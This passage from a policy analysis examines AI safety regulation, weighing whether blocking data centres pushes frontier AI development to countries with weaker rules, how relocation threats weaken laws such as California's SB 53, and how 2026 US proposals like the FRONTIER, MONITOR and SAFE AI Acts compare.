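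Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the filings against the claim that America shouldn't regulate AI because China won't. They conclude that if America was waiting for China to regulate too, China had already done so. The filings show that a government can review models before release without stopping a fast-moving industry. They are much weaker evidence that China guards against the dangers that worry American safety regulators. The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden political subjects and still help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53, by contrast, covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and doesn't regulate political content.

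China has also published a voluntary framework that covers weapons and loss of control, so its officials know about these risks. Graylin and Rosenwasser see Beijing's advice to Chinese laboratories not to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which were better than the domestic chips available to them, as another sign of restraint. But the government was trying to create demand for Chinese chips, so the advice is stronger evidence of a wish for self-sufficiency than of caution over AI.

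### Whether relocation would make AI more dangerous

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the host country matters for safety because authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures. An AI race led by such governments would therefore make catastrophic accidents more likely. They recommend that democracies adopt common standards for reporting incidents.

The argument is stronger for a race that authoritarian governments lead than for an American company that rents computing power from one. The company would still have to report to California and Brussels, but outsiders would find it harder to check those reports. Near xAI's site in Memphis, a community group did its own air monitoring and the NAACP went to court. Residents near a data centre in Abu Dhabi would have much less freedom to do either. This scrutiny has mostly concerned turbines rather than models,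 but reporters and former employees also reveal safety problems, and they can speak more freely in Tennessee than in Abu Dhabi.

Relocation could also sharpen competition among governments and among developers. A government that wants the investment has a reason to drop conditions its neighbours don't impose. Developers that lost time finding new sites might try to make it up by testing their models less.

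Slower building could, however, give governments time to write and enforce safety rules. Brookings warns that a pause helps only if officials use it to collect data, require transparency and involve residents, though it was writing about data centres' effects on their neighbours. A pause on approvals would also be slow to affect frontier AI. An American data centre takes about two years to start running after approval, so a state that stopped approving projects in January 2027 would hardly reduce the supply of compute until early 2029. A halt that also stopped work under way, as Sanders's bill would, could take effect within months.

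The balance depends on how much of the blocked capacity ends up in countries with weaker rules. Let R be the capacity that is never built, W the capacity that moves to such countries, and k the risk from a gigawatt there compared with a gigawatt at home. If risk is proportional to capacity, the restriction lowers total risk as long as

k < 1 + R / W

In the earlier invented example, a rule blocked 10 gigawatts, of which 2.5 were never built and 1 went to a country with weaker rules. The rule would make the world safer unless a gigawatt in that country was more than 3.5 times as dangerous as one at home. If only 1 gigawatt had never been built and 4 had gone to countries with weaker rules, the threshold would fall to 1.25 times.

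For an American company in the Gulf, k is probably a little above 1 today, because most of its duties would still apply there. For a rival that ignored those duties, k could be much higher. Risk is unlikely to be proportional to capacity, since one reckless training run could do more harm than ten careful ones. The formula also leaves out rivals that gain ground even when no blocked project moves to them.

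### Laws that weaken although nobody moves

Fear of relocation can weaken a safety law before any company has packed a box. Suppose legislators think a rule would bring a safety benefit worth S, that there is a probability p that it would drive the industry away, and that this would cost the state L. They will pass the rule only if

S > p × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule has a benefit of 10 and an exodus of companies would cause a loss of 200. If the real chance of an exodus is 1%, the expected loss is 2 and the rule is worth passing. But if companies persuade legislators that the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 20 and the rule fails. The legislators never find out that they were wrong, because the companies stay, as they would have anyway. A company also risks little by warning that it might relocate. OpenAI suffered no obvious harm from hinting that it might leave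 places where it then stayed.

California's experience fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. A California Assembly staff analysis called SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed, and described its approach as very light-touch. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. But he also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he had the industry's location in mind. SB 53 also follows a report by experts he convened, so he might have wanted a narrower law even if no company could have moved.

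The federal government has also worried about driving AI development away. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that concern about overregulation led the government to oppose state attempts to regulate frontier AI. International meetings have meanwhile shifted their focus from safety to investment and sovereignty. Even so, CSIS sees a consensus forming around rules that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. These rules burden companies least, which may be why lobbying did not defeat them.

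The fear that developers will leave can also improve a law's design, because it gives legislators a good reason to write rules that cover anyone who does business in the state, as SB 1047 would have done.

### Safety and jobs in one bill

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that combined frontier safety with workers' concerns. It had separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

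House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the July version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

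There is only weak evidence that the workforce title caused the larger draft to fail. The draft's override of state laws gave Democrats and unions a strong reason to oppose it regardless of its jobs provisions. A duty to disclose layoffs is also a mild form of job protection. The shorter bill has not become law either. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

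By early December Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to do the checking. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

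None of the three overrides stronger state laws, a marked change from the summer and from a Senate draft that Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described in September. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If the SAFE AI Act passed in that form, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would continue to apply to developers that trained abroad.

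Relocation would probably weaken the SAFE AI Act more than the other two, because the Act relies on government staff inside the company, who can see much more than an outside auditor but also need the company's cooperation. Evaluators could test a model over the internet while it ran in Norway, but it would be harder for them to check whether the company was training a second, undisclosed model there. For that, the American government would need the host country's permission to inspect the site, or reliable records of where the chips were and what they were doing.

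None of the three appears to contain job protections. People who want to combine job protection with AI safety can argue that far more voters fear for their jobs than worry about biological weapons. Unions also have members, money and experience getting bills passed, as California's 2026 workplace laws show. A safety bill without union support has to rely on experts and on alarm after incidents like the Hugging Face breach, and that alarm may fade.

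But a bill that combined safety rules with limits on replacing workers would face opposition to both. A frontier safety law applies to a handful of developers, several of which have asked for regulation. Limits on replacing workers would apply to every employer, so banks, hospitals and retailers would lobby against a bill they would otherwise ignore. The combined bill would also make warnings about relocation more believable, since a strict limit on automation could send call-centre work abroad. Opponents could then use that risk to weaken the safety rules as well.

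California enacted its AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025 and its main workplace AI laws separately a year later. It is only one state, and its legislature is friendly to unions, but it shows that workers' groups don't have to wait for one bill that covers everything. Sanders's moratorium puts all its conditions in a single package, so a senator who wanted approval of new models but opposed the union requirements would have to accept both or leave the halt in place.

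One clause of the SAFE AI Act could help workers by slowing automation, though it does not mention them. It would let the government's AI testing centre require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which could include compute. Unlike a ban on building data centres, such a limit could still apply to an American developer using a data centre in Norway, because it would bind the company. It would not bind a Chinese developer outside American jurisdiction. Hashim and colleagues report that emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the Act early in 2027, the limits on pace would probably not begin before the second half of 2028.
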